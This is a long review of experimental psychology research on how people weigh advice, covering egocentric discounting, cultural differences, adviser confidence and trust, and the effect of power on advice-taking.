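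Egocentric discounting is more than a habit of ignoring small disagreements. Himmelstein and Budescu applied the dual hurdle model to data on distances between capitals from Schultze and colleagues. They found that near advice got little weight mainly because people declined it at the first stage. But the general tendency to favour one's own opinion came from the second stage, where people who compromised stayed closer to their own estimate.

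Ignoring advice close to one's own estimate usually makes little difference to accuracy. If someone guesses 1,000 km and hears 1,050 km, moving to the midpoint changes the answer by only 25 km. Large disagreements matter more, because if two estimates are 300 km apart, at least one is off by 150 km or more. The experiments don't show whether people are wrong to give distant advice less weight. The computer based the advice on each person's own estimate, not the true distance, so disagreement was no evidence of who was right.

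### Differences between countries

Most judge-advisor experiments took place in Western countries. Psychologists have suggested that people in collectivist societies, which emphasise harmony with others, might take more advice than people in individualist ones, which emphasise autonomy. Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2012 with students in France and Japan. The Japanese students followed advice more, but they did so by adopting it outright, although the researchers had expected them to compromise.

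Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, argue that the French-Japanese comparison was unfair. Some of its questions concerned Western history, such as when Marilyn Monroe died, and the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate. People take more advice on difficult questions, so the difficulty could explain the result without any cultural difference.

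Schultze and Chen therefore devised a task that needs no local knowledge. Participants estimate the annual rainfall in various regions from a few imperfect measurements. A simulated colleague then gives an estimate based on different but equally precise measurements and reveals how many there were. The best weight of advice is the colleague's share of all the measurements, if both average their own.

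Because participants can see how well informed each side is, the task is an unusually clean test of egocentric discounting. In a first study with 83 German students, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.44 when both sides had the same number of measurements, though the best weight was 0.50. Students who had no measurements gave an informed colleague's estimate a weight of 0.89, when they should have adopted it fully. They also gave a weight of 0.08 to estimates they knew were random guesses.

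The second study compared 149 German and 142 Chinese students, who all saw identical measurements and advice for 12 regions. The Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 and the German students 0.37. Both groups discounted it, since the best weight was 0.50 on average. The Chinese students most often averaged the advice with their own estimate, while the German students most often ignored it. In both groups the weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, and students gave less weight to advice that was very close to or very far from their own estimates. A separate Chinese study, *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, also found a curved relationship between distance and weight.

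The German students responded more to the quality of the advice. When the colleague had six measurements instead of three, they raised the weight they gave the advice by about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 among the Chinese students. The best response would have been a rise of about 17 points, so both groups reacted too little. People who habitually average are less likely to ignore good advice, but they are also slower to favour the better-informed side.

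A gap of 7 percentage points is small compared with the differences within each country. Schultze and Chen note that the average weight on advice in published studies ranges from under 20% to almost 80% in German samples and from 24% to 65% in Chinese ones. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of individualism amid that much variation, so its null finding is weak evidence that culture makes no difference.

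The cause of the gap is uncertain. Better arithmetic probably doesn't explain it, because both groups were about equally good at averaging their own measurements. The gap may reflect a difference between Germany and China in how comfortable people are with ambiguity, since someone who dislikes it may resolve a disagreement by ignoring the other opinion. The Chinese students were also about five years younger on average, and may have felt more obliged to make an effort for the experimenter.

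## Why people discount advice

People can average opinions when none of them is their own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they received the same feedback on past accuracy in both tasks. An explanation of discounting therefore has to account for what changes when one of the opinions is the decision-maker's own.

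A general reluctance to change one's mind probably doesn't explain why people discount advice. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed experiments from psychology, economics and the study of cultural evolution. In several of them, participants who repeatedly chose between options with uncertain payoffs learned well from their own results but made poor use of what they knew about other people's choices. In one of these experiments, 12 of 40 participants ignored the majority's choice, although following it would have earned them more.

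### People know only their own reasons

In the best-known explanation, people weight an opinion by the evidence they can find for it, and they can recall the evidence behind their own opinion but not the adviser's (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*; Yaniv, 2004, *Receiving Other People's Advice*). If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they recall more evidence for their own opinion. When 30 students estimated the dates of historical events, the more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33. This is weak support, since better-informed people ought to rely more on themselves whatever the cause of discounting.

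Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods and prevented some of them from forming an opinion of their own. One group saw the name of the food, gave an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. A "blindfolded" group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter. Students in the first group kept their own estimate in 52.5% of cases, while blindfolded students chose the first estimate in their list in only 12.3%. The blindfolded students were less confident but more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76 for the first group.

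This fits the idea that people favour the opinion they have reasons for, but it also fits most rival explanations, because someone with no opinion has nothing of their own to favour.

*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a more direct test, in which Soll and Mannes took away participants' reasons by withholding the cues on which they had based their first estimates. Participants discounted advice just as much without the cues.

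Another test asked participants to consider a peer's reasons. In an online discussion of *The cost of collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2011), Julia Minson reported that this made them discount the peer's estimate more, because they judged those reasons to be worse than their own. But the participants had to imagine the reasons. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who could exchange arguments discounted each other less. Not knowing an adviser's reasons may therefore add to discounting, but it is not the whole cause.

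### People think they are better than the adviser

People often overrate their own abilities, which could explain why they discount advice. But they would have to overrate themselves a lot, because giving advice a weight of 0.2 is right only if the adviser's typical error is twice the decision-maker's, assuming independent errors and no bias.

Soll and Mannes asked participants to rate their own ability and their advisers'. Participants overrated themselves, but they still discounted advice after the researchers controlled for this. This is evidence that overrating themselves does not fully explain why people discount advice. However, a rating is an imperfect measure of what someone believes, so controlling for it may remove only part of the effect of that belief.

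Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, argue that people discount advice because they combine confidence in their own judgment with low trust in the advice. They asked 50 people to estimate the number of coins in photographs. On scales from 0 to 6, participants' average confidence in their own estimates was 3.43 and their average trust in the advice was 2.22. The two ratings accounted for about half of the variation in how much weight people gave the advice. In a second study, they blurred the photographs for some participants, which made them less confident. These participants gave advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for those who saw clear photographs.

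The results with blurred photographs are good evidence that confidence affects discounting. The evidence on trust in these two studies is weaker, because participants rated the advice after deciding how far to follow it and may have given it low ratings to match that decision. Morin and colleagues point out that saying people trust others less than themselves does not explain why they do.

### The first answer as an anchor

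Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. If a decision-maker's first estimate works as an anchor, most people should move a short way towards the advice, and discounting should disappear when they make no first estimate.

Neither prediction fits the evidence well. Individual answers cluster at ignoring the advice, averaging it with one's own estimate, and adopting it, and a habit of small adjustments would not produce that pattern. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also ran a version of the calorie experiment in which nobody gave a first estimate. Participants who knew the name of the food still ended up further from the average of the six estimates than the blindfolded ones (69 calories against 43). They may have formed a private estimate, but if so, they discounted the advice because they had an opinion, not because they had written down a number. The blindfolded students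 also had a number at the top of their list, and it had little effect on their answers.

### Consistency and the search for support

People may discount advice because they want to stick to an answer they have already given. Yaniv doubts that this explains much, because the desire to be consistent is strongest when people answer in public or have to justify themselves. His participants answered privately, on a computer, and earned more for accuracy. In another version of the calorie experiment, blindfolded participants gave an estimate and then learned the name of the food. They changed their estimate in about 80% of cases, so entering a number did not by itself commit them to it.

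People may also discount advice because they look for reasons to support whatever they think is their own opinion, even if those reasons played no part in forming it. Trouche and colleagues call this "biased access to reasons". In the "rational" version of the access explanation, people instead rely on the reasons that led them to their answer. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary experiment, because the opinion people think is theirs is the one they formed.

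### Swapping the two opinions

To separate them, Trouche and colleagues asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed each person their own answers again next to another participant's. On one question, the researchers switched the labels. Someone who had answered 62, for example, read that they had answered 76 and that the other participant had answered 62. When the researchers later described the switch, 23% of participants said they had noticed it, and the analysis excludes them.

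If people rely on the reasons that led to their answer, they should give the "advice" a weight above 0.5, because those reasons should now favour it. They gave it 0.39, favouring a number they had never given over one they had given minutes earlier.

However, they gave this disguised advice more weight than ordinary advice, which got only 0.23. They may have remembered some of their original reasons. Another cause, Trouche and colleagues suggest, is that people tend to believe statements they have encountered before, and only the disguised advice was a familiar number. Three further experiments controlled for familiarity.

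| Number presented as the participant's own answer | Weight on ordinary advice | Weight on own answer disguised as advice |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| The participant's answer for another country | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, with both numbers lowered by 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The same again, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The last experiment tested whether biased access to reasons explains discounting. Finding supportive reasons takes time, so people told to hurry should discount advice less. They did not, and people who took longer to answer did not discount more. But participants told to hurry still took an average of 5.4 seconds, which is long enough to think of a reason, compared with 6.3 seconds without the instruction. The result makes a deliberate search for supportive reasons less likely but doesn't rule out a quick one.

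Another limitation of the experiments is that participants with good reasons for an answer were probably more likely to notice the switch, and so to drop out of the analysis. Those who remained may have had few reasons. The swaps therefore show that people can discount advice without relying on their original reasons, but they do not show that such reasons never matter. They also are not evidence against anchoring, since people could have anchored on whichever number they believed was theirs.

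An earlier experiment by Nigel Harvey and Clare Harries, which Trouche and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Participants combined four forecasts, and they gave extra weight to a forecast if it was their own earlier one or if it was merely labelled as their own.

### Wariness of other people

Trouche and colleagues conclude that people discount advice by default because other people's interests differ from their own. They call this "vigilant conservatism". The idea builds on *Epistemic Vigilance* (Dan Sperber and colleagues, 2010), which argues that a disposition to vigilance probably evolved alongside human communication. Unlike a person's own eyes and memory, a speaker may gain from misleading that person. It is therefore safer for people to favour their existing beliefs when a message conflicts with them, unless the speaker is clearly trustworthy or offers a good argument.

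This explanation concerns the purpose of discounting, so it can be true alongside explanations of how discounting works in the mind. For instance, overconfidence could be what makes people suitably wary. Because the explanation is compatible with so many others, few results could refute it. Its most distinctive prediction is that people will still discount advice when every other cause is absent, a condition that the label-swapping experiments come close to meeting but don't quite meet.

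#### Simulated populations

Advice is often worse outside the laboratory than in experiments. Some advisers have something to sell. Others are honest but give the question less thought than the person who has to live with the answer. A habit of discounting advice could therefore serve people well over a lifetime, even if it makes them less accurate in experiments.

Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, a thesis chapter, tested whether such a habit could evolve. Each simulated population had 1,000 agents, which made 60 decisions each and then reproduced. In the two simulations with numerical estimates, an agent's final answer was a weighted average of its own estimate and another agent's advice. More accurate agents were likelier to have offspring, which inherited their parent's weight of advice, with a 1% chance of a small random change. With honest and equally good advice,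 the weight settled at 0.5 in long runs. Jaquiery then made the advice worse in three ways:

- **Misleading advice.** Advisers occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. The weight of advice fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, a typical range in experiments, when this happened in only 0.6% to 0.9% of cases. At those rates, more than half of the agents would never receive misleading advice in their lives.
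- **Careless advice.** Advisers were honest, but their advice contained more random error than their own estimates did. About 30% more was enough to bring the weight into the same range.
- **Misunderstood confidence.** Agents judged whether a quantity was above or below 50 and told each other how sure they were. All were honest and equally able on average, but some expressed the same confidence more strongly than others. Discounting evolved here too, because agents misread how sure their advisers were.

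The direction of these results is more convincing than the rates. By the formula for the best weight, honest advice with a 30% larger typical error should get a weight of 0.37, not far above the simulated range. But the chapter describes misleading answers as shifted by only three times the adviser's typical error, and if 0.9% of answers were misleading in this way, the advice should still get about 0.47. The formula is a rough guide because agents differed in ability and the simulation scored absolute errors, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.47 and the simulated range. To justify weights that low, misleading advice would have to be much more common than 1% or far more extreme.

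The simulations' results also depend on the agents' limited abilities. The agents cannot get feedback, tell a good adviser from a bad one, reject implausible advice or change the weight they give to advice during their lives. An agent that could do any of these things could protect itself against bad advice and still use good advice fully. The results also depend on how agents reproduce. Jaquiery notes that if only the best agent had offspring, it would probably be a trusting agent that happened never to receive bad advice.

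People can, at least in part, adjust how much advice they take to the quality of the adviser. Jaquiery describes a task in which Soll and Mannes paired participants with better, equal or worse advisers. Participants took the most advice from the better advisers, but still gave more weight to their own estimates. Discounting advice can be harmful outside the laboratory. Morin and colleagues point to vaccine refusal as a case where people lose by trusting others too little.

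#### Advisers known to be honest

If people discount advice because they fear being misled, they should stop when they know that the adviser is honest. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, describes two experiments that tested this prediction. Participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. They read that one would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. In fact, the same computer procedure produced both sets of advice.

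Participants also rated the honesty of each piece of advice. When they rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the honest adviser and 0.48 if it came from the other adviser. In the second experiment, each question had a new adviser from either an honest or a partly dishonest group, and the weights were 0.55 for the honest group and 0.44 for the other. Suspicion therefore reduces the weight people give to advice even when the advice itself seems honest.

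A promise of honesty did not remove discounting. Participants gave the advice weights of 0.67 and 0.55, but the advisers were much more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, the honest adviser's average error was about 8 years, against 19 for participants' first estimates. If average errors are a fair guide to error variance, the best weight was about 0.85 in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second, so participants still gave the advice too little weight. The true shortfall is probably larger, because Jaquiery excluded people who almost never changed their answers. However, the samples were small, with 17 and 46 people after exclusions, and participants could not know exactly how good the advisers were.

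Ilan Yaniv proposed a stricter test in *Exploiting the wisdom of others* (2011), an online exchange with Hugo Mercier, one of Trouche's co-authors. Experimenters would pay advisers according to the decision-maker's accuracy, so advisers would lose money by misleading anyone. If distrust causes discounting, the discounting should then disappear. Mercier replied that people might discount anyway, because perfectly shared interests are so rare that human minds may not be equipped for them. He suggested studying close relatives instead. His reply is reasonable for a theory about evolution, but it means that discounting of honest advisers is not evidence for or against vigilance.

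### An adviser that can explain itself

An AI adviser can explain its reasons at whatever length the decision-maker wants. The evidence suggests that this would reduce discounting but not eliminate it, because people discount advice even when they no longer have access to their own reasons. Good arguments can also overcome a vigilant person's default of discounting advice. That person still has reason to worry about the adviser's motives, though, because an adviser that wanted to mislead could argue well too.

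The other explanations for discounting still apply, almost unchanged. Someone who has already formed an opinion can still anchor on it, look for flaws in the adviser's long explanation, or believe that they know better. The adviser's reasons help with that last problem only if they change the person's view of who is more accurate.

Asking the AI before forming an opinion might avoid discounting altogether, as blindfolding did. But the blindfolded students had six people's estimates to combine, while someone who consults one AI without an estimate of their own has nothing to average its answer with.

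## How people respond to an adviser's expertise and confidence

Decision-makers usually have to guess how accurate an adviser is from cues such as the adviser's title, past answers and apparent confidence. A cue is useful only if it helps distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and people are not always swayed most by the cues that do this best.

### Labels and track records

The simplest cue to expertise is a label. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people on average gave more weight to advice when experimenters called the adviser an expert. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, summarise other research which found that people also give more weight to advice based on more information, and hesitate to follow advisers who were inaccurate before. How reliable a label is depends on the test used to assign it. In an experiment the researcher vouches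 for the adviser, whereas a job title may reflect seniority more than accuracy.

A track record is more direct evidence, but someone who judges advisers by their first few answers will often trust the wrong one. Suppose one adviser answers two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time and another just guesses. Over ten questions, the better adviser has a 15% chance of getting no more than five right, and the guesser has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right.

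Yaniv and Kleinberger measured how participants weighted advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants quickly formed an opinion of an adviser and then revised it unevenly, which suggests that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

Whether this asymmetry is a mistake depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose that on easy questions good advisers are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%. A right answer multiplies the odds that an adviser is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while a wrong answer divides them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. One wrong answer outweighs three right ones, so a decision-maker should react more strongly to a wrong answer than to a right one. On hard questions the reverse can hold. If good advisers are right 40% of the time and poor ones 10%, a right answer multiplies the odds by 4 and a wrong one divides them by only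 1.5. People who always punish mistakes more than they reward successes will judge advisers on hard questions too harshly. If they also stop paying for an adviser's answers after an early mistake, they will never find out whether it was bad luck.

### The confidence heuristic

The "confidence heuristic" is the habit of treating an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy. In Price and Stone's (2004) *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so that stated confidence roughly matched results, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought an adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many correct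 predictions they thought the adviser had made.

Overconfidence can make an adviser's probability forecasts less accurate. Suppose two advisers favour the same stocks, and 70% of those stocks rise. The calibrated adviser gives each stock a 70% chance of rising, and the overconfident adviser gives each a 90% chance. They pick the right direction equally often, but the average squared error is 0.21 for the calibrated forecasts and 0.25 for the overconfident ones. Giving every stock a 50% chance would also produce an error of 0.25, so by this measure the overconfident forecasts are no better than those of someone who knows nothing about the stocks.

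Relying on an adviser's confidence makes more sense when the adviser has a reason to be honest about doubts. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) reported that more confident advisers were more persuasive in experiments where advisers expressed their natural confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that confidence and accuracy were correlated in those experiments, and that advisers earned rewards when the decision-maker was right. Many professional advisers instead earn money when clients buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

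Some people distrust very confident advisers. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) measured how reflective people are with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard are more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Both results may be right, because people who enjoy thinking hard don't necessarily check their first answers.

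Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser can gain credibility by being less confident on average, as long as their confidence varies more. This is a sensible cue up to a point, because someone who is 90% sure of everything is not distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. But the variation is useful only if the adviser is more confident when right, and an adviser who wants to impress can fake the variation.

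### When confident advisers prove wrong

Confidence can backfire when people notice an adviser's mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked participants to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to the magazine The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but they found the unconfident witness more credible after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day.

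MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded from two later experiments with opposing witnesses that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains whom people believe. They argued that people assume a confident person is probably right until they have evidence of that person's calibration, and then judge by that evidence.

Participants in these experiments learned about the mistakes without any effort. Sah and colleagues suspected that this was why the results differed from Price and Stone's, and tested the idea with advice on a numerical question. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands, saw which band an adviser favoured and how sure the adviser was, and then revised the probabilities. The experimenters told participants that the adviser had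 seen full-body pictures.

The advisers were fictional. For the first five photographs, each participant's adviser was either always right or always wrong, and either very confident (95% on average) or not (30%). Participants learned the true weight after each of these answers. For the last five photographs, the advice was always right, but participants saw no confidence ratings and got no feedback.

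People rated confident advisers who had been wrong as the least credible, at 2.23 on average, compared with 2.84 for unconfident advisers who had been equally wrong. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones were rated more credible (4.00 against 3.67). But confidence made no significant difference to how far people followed the advice. They gave accurate advisers an average weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54.

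A weight of 0.54 is surprisingly high for advisers with such a bad record, and it was still 0.50 on the first five photographs, when the advisers were wrong every time. The way Sah and colleagues calculated the weight may explain part of this. They divided absolute distances, so a participant who moved away from the advice counted as having moved towards it.

In the second study, 377 people judged five photographs under one of three conditions. Some learned for free how accurate their adviser had been on each photograph, some never learned, and some could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

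| Feedback on the adviser | Weight on confident advisers | Weight on unconfident advisers | Difference between accurate and inaccurate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) | 0.82 against 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | None (0.77 against 0.79) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significant |

When feedback was for sale, only 44% of participants bought any. Participants were less likely to check the advisers they followed most. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. This matters outside the laboratory, where checking an adviser's record nearly always takes time or money.

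People who never bought feedback gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Those who did buy it weighted the two almost equally (0.67 and 0.68). Feedback may have stopped the buyers from relying on confidence, but they chose to buy it, so they may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with. The comparison between free feedback and no feedback is better evidence because the experimenters assigned those conditions at random.

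People's opinions of an adviser were also a poor guide to how closely they followed the advice. Participants who received no feedback on accuracy were more cautious about confident, accurate advisers, rating their credibility at 3.54, compared with 4.41 among participants who could see how accurate the same advisers were. But both groups followed the advice about equally, with weights of 0.89 and 0.84 respectively.

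### Learning from agreement

People who are never told the right answers can still learn something about an adviser. Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung argued in 2021 that people do this by noticing whether the adviser agrees with them when they are sure of their own answer.

The arithmetic is simple for questions with two possible answers. Let c be the probability that the decision-maker is right and a the probability that the adviser is right. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

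probability of agreement = ca + (1 − c)(1 − a)

Suppose the decision-maker is 95% sure of an answer, and is right to be. An adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree in 77% of such cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 59%. Over many questions, the 18-point gap is easy to notice. If the decision-maker has only a 55% chance of being right, the two advisers agree in 53% and 51% of cases, so the decision-maker can learn almost nothing from agreement about which adviser is better.

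The method works only if the decision-maker's confidence is justified. Someone who feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time in just 62% of cases, and will conclude that the adviser is right only about 63% of the time. Overconfident people will therefore underrate good advisers, because they blame the adviser for disagreements caused by their own errors.

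The errors also have to be independent. If both people learned the same false fact, the adviser will agree when the decision-maker is confident but wrong, and the decision-maker will trust the adviser more because of their shared mistake.

### An experiment with seven advisers

Most experiments vary one cue at a time and compare the weight people give to advice with a simple standard such as equal weighting. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) varied several cues and calculated the best possible answer to every question.

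Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, some moving together and the rest at random. They estimated the direction of the shared movement and rated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. Each participant worked through 54 trials with each of seven advisers, which the researchers built from the participant's own record:

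- One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and one 20 points less.
- One was 20 points more confident on average, and one 20 points less, though both were as accurate as the participant.
- One was much more confident when right than when wrong, and another was equally confident either way. Both matched the participant in accuracy and average confidence.
- One matched the participant in every respect.

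The third pair differed in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an adviser's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Calibration usually means that average confidence matches average accuracy, so an adviser can be well calibrated and still give no hint of which answers to trust.

In the first experiment, 46 participants had to learn about each adviser from feedback. In the second, 43 participants also saw their own and the adviser's accuracy, average confidence and sensitivity before each set of trials. The benchmark was a Bayesian model that calculated the most probable direction from the participant's and adviser's estimates, their confidence ratings, and what the participant could have known about both of them by then.

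Advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. The table shows how many more percentage points participants could have gained.

| Adviser | Shortfall when participants learned from feedback | Shortfall when participants also knew both sides' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence closely tracked accuracy | 8 | 6 |
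| Same as the participant | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | Not significant |
| More confident | 3 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Less accurate | 1 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 (not significant) | Not significant |

Participants fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached when they had the best advisers. In the first experiment, the more accurate adviser raised their accuracy by 16 points, more than any other, but they still ended 6 points below the adviser and would have done better by copying every answer. The benchmark was about 6 points more accurate than the adviser because it also used the participants' own estimates, which added information even though they were less accurate.

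#### What went wrong

The average weight of advice was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. It should have been about 0.5, because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants gave even the more accurate adviser a weight below 0.5.

Participants also adjusted too little to differences in accuracy. Zonca and colleagues estimated that in the first experiment, an adviser who was 20 points more accurate gained about 0.06 in weight, compared with a benchmark of about 0.17. An adviser who was 20 points more confident on average, but no more accurate, also gained about 0.06, roughly twice the benchmark for confidence. Participants therefore rewarded confidence as much as accuracy, even though they saw the right answer after every trial. Free feedback had largely removed the effect of confidence in the experiments by Sah and colleagues, but their advisers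 were always right or always wrong, which is much easier to notice.

When an adviser was unusually sure of a particular answer, participants moved towards it much less than they should have, even though this was the more useful kind of confidence signal. They also underused changes in their own confidence, but only about a seventh as much.

Poor knowledge of the advisers explains some of this. In the first experiment, participants thought the more accurate adviser was only 10 points better than they were and the less accurate one only 6 points worse. They also failed to notice which advisers' confidence was informative. Giving participants this information in the second experiment did not significantly change how close their weights came to the benchmark overall, though it helped them respond somewhat better to differences in confidence. The two experiments had different participants and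 fewer than 50 each, so the comparison may have missed a small benefit of disclosure.

In the first experiment, participants estimated their own accuracy at 55% and their advisers' at 56% on average, both about 10 points too high. They still gave the advice a weight of 0.36, so a belief that they were better than their advisers does not explain why they discounted it. Fear of being misled is also an unlikely explanation, since participants knew that the advisers were artificial and could check every answer.

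Zonca and colleagues instead blame two errors in how people combine information. People favour their own judgment by default, and they fail to apply what they know about an adviser in general to the particular question. Someone may know that an adviser is right far more often than they are, and still not take this into account when the two disagree.

The one-third of participants whose weights were closest to the benchmark gained an average of 13 points of accuracy, while the one-third furthest from it gained only 0 to 2 points from most advisers. Part of this difference is an artifact of the method, because the researchers ranked people on the same trials they used to measure the gains.

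The benchmark is also demanding, because the model uses every past trial and combines all the cues, which no person can do in a few seconds. Some of the shortfall may therefore be unavoidable. People's failure to match the more accurate adviser is harder to excuse, because copying that adviser's answers takes no calculation.

### Advisers who show trust

People also respond to cues that have nothing to do with accuracy. In five studies with 1,599 participants, Haran and Weisel tested whether people follow an adviser more after the adviser has shown trust in them.

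Four of the studies began with a version of the trust game, which economists use to measure trust. The adviser had 10 points and could send the participant either all of them or one. The experimenters tripled whatever the adviser sent, and the participant would later decide how much to return. Sending all 10 showed that the adviser trusted the participant to return a fair share. The advisers knew nothing about the participants and earned rewards for accurate advice but not for persuading anyone.

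In one study, participants saw a grid of coloured cells for one second and judged which of two colours was more common. Their advisers had seen it for eight seconds. Participants who disagreed with their adviser switched to the adviser's answer 62.5% of the time if the adviser had trusted them, and 37.6% of the time if not.

Another study varied the quality of the advice. Participants estimated the average of 100 numbers after seeing 10 of them, and their advisers had seen either 20 or 5. The best weight of advice was 0.72 for the better-informed advisers and 0.31 for the others. Participants gave more weight to trusting advisers in both cases, so trust did not help them distinguish good advice from bad. The extra weight brought them closer to the best weight, though still below it, when the adviser was well informed, but led them to give the advice too much weight when the adviser was poorly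 informed.

People seem to treat trust partly as information about the adviser. Gratitude for the points, 30 for a trusted participant and 3 for a distrusted one, can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared when participants only watched the adviser trust or distrust someone else. There was no significant effect when one person trusted them and an unrelated person gave the advice. Across three of the studies, participants estimated that trusting advisers had been accurate in about one more round out of eight than distrusting ones, although the advice was the same.

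In the fifth study, 202 employed people in Israel imagined a senior colleague who either chose them to lead an important presentation or passed them over. In the scenario, the colleague recommended a candidate for a job in their department a month later. Participants said they would be more likely to take the recommendation if the colleague had trusted them with the presentation. They also rated a trusting colleague as more competent, which partly accounted for the effect. The choice was hypothetical, so this is weaker evidence than the other four studies, but the effect appeared without any payment from the colleague or a question with a right answer.

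## How the decision-maker's power, expertise and confidence affect advice-taking

Power is control over other people's outcomes, such as their pay or their jobs. Expertise is real skill at the judgment in question, and confidence is how sure someone is that their own answer is right. The three don't always go together. A new minister may have power over a department without knowing its subject, and a junior analyst may know the subject well but doubt her own estimates.

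Power, expertise and confidence could each lower the weight that a decision-maker gives to advice, but only expertise is a good reason in itself, because the best weight depends on how accurate the decision-maker and the adviser are. Confidence justifies a lower weight only if the decision-maker is more accurate than the adviser, and confidence is often a weak guide to accuracy. Power by itself does not change the best weight, but it could justify discounting advice if powerful people have better information than their advisers or hear mostly from people who want something from them.

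### Feeling powerful

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, give reasons why power could either reduce or increase advice-taking. Powerful people depend less on others, so they may see less need for advice. But they are also good at focusing on whatever serves their goals, which good advice would do.

In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then rated their confidence, saw another person's estimates and revised their own. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident,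 though their first estimates were no more accurate.

The advice in that experiment was always correct to the nearest dollar, so anyone who took more of it was bound to be more accurate. See and colleagues tested whether power harms accuracy when advice is fallible. They asked 126 students to estimate tuition fees at seven US universities and showed them, as advice, estimates that earlier students had actually made.

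| | Wrote about having power | Wrote about lacking power |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Average error of final estimates | $10,015 | $8,748 |
| Average error if they had always taken the midpoint | $8,473 | $8,250 |
| Accuracy lost by not averaging | $1,542 | $498 |

The difference in final error could be chance (p = 0.086). The difference in the last row is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but it is larger than the weights would predict. People who give advice a weight of 0.19 should lose about one and a half times as much accuracy as equally accurate people who give it a weight of 0.25, but the observed loss was three times as large. The experiment is therefore better evidence that power reduces advice-taking than it is of how much accuracy people lose as a result.

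Confidence explains part of the effect of power. When See and colleagues controlled for confidence, the effect shrank by about half among the students but by only about an eighth in the coin experiment. A reduced tendency to consider other people's perspectives did not explain the rest. In a separate study of 63 students, those who rated themselves as more powerful gave advice less weight, and mood did not explain the link.

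### Ignoring experts

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, predicted that powerful people would not listen even to an adviser who clearly knows more than they do. An expert has some power because the decision-maker needs their knowledge. Someone who feels powerful may take this as a challenge, try to prove the expert wrong and become more confident in their own answer.

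Tost and colleagues had participants write similar essays about power and guess people's weights from photographs or the value of coins in jars. In their first experiment, 107 students knew nothing about the adviser's ability. Those who had written about having power ignored the advice on 66% of judgments, compared with 34% in the control group and 26% among those who had written about lacking power.

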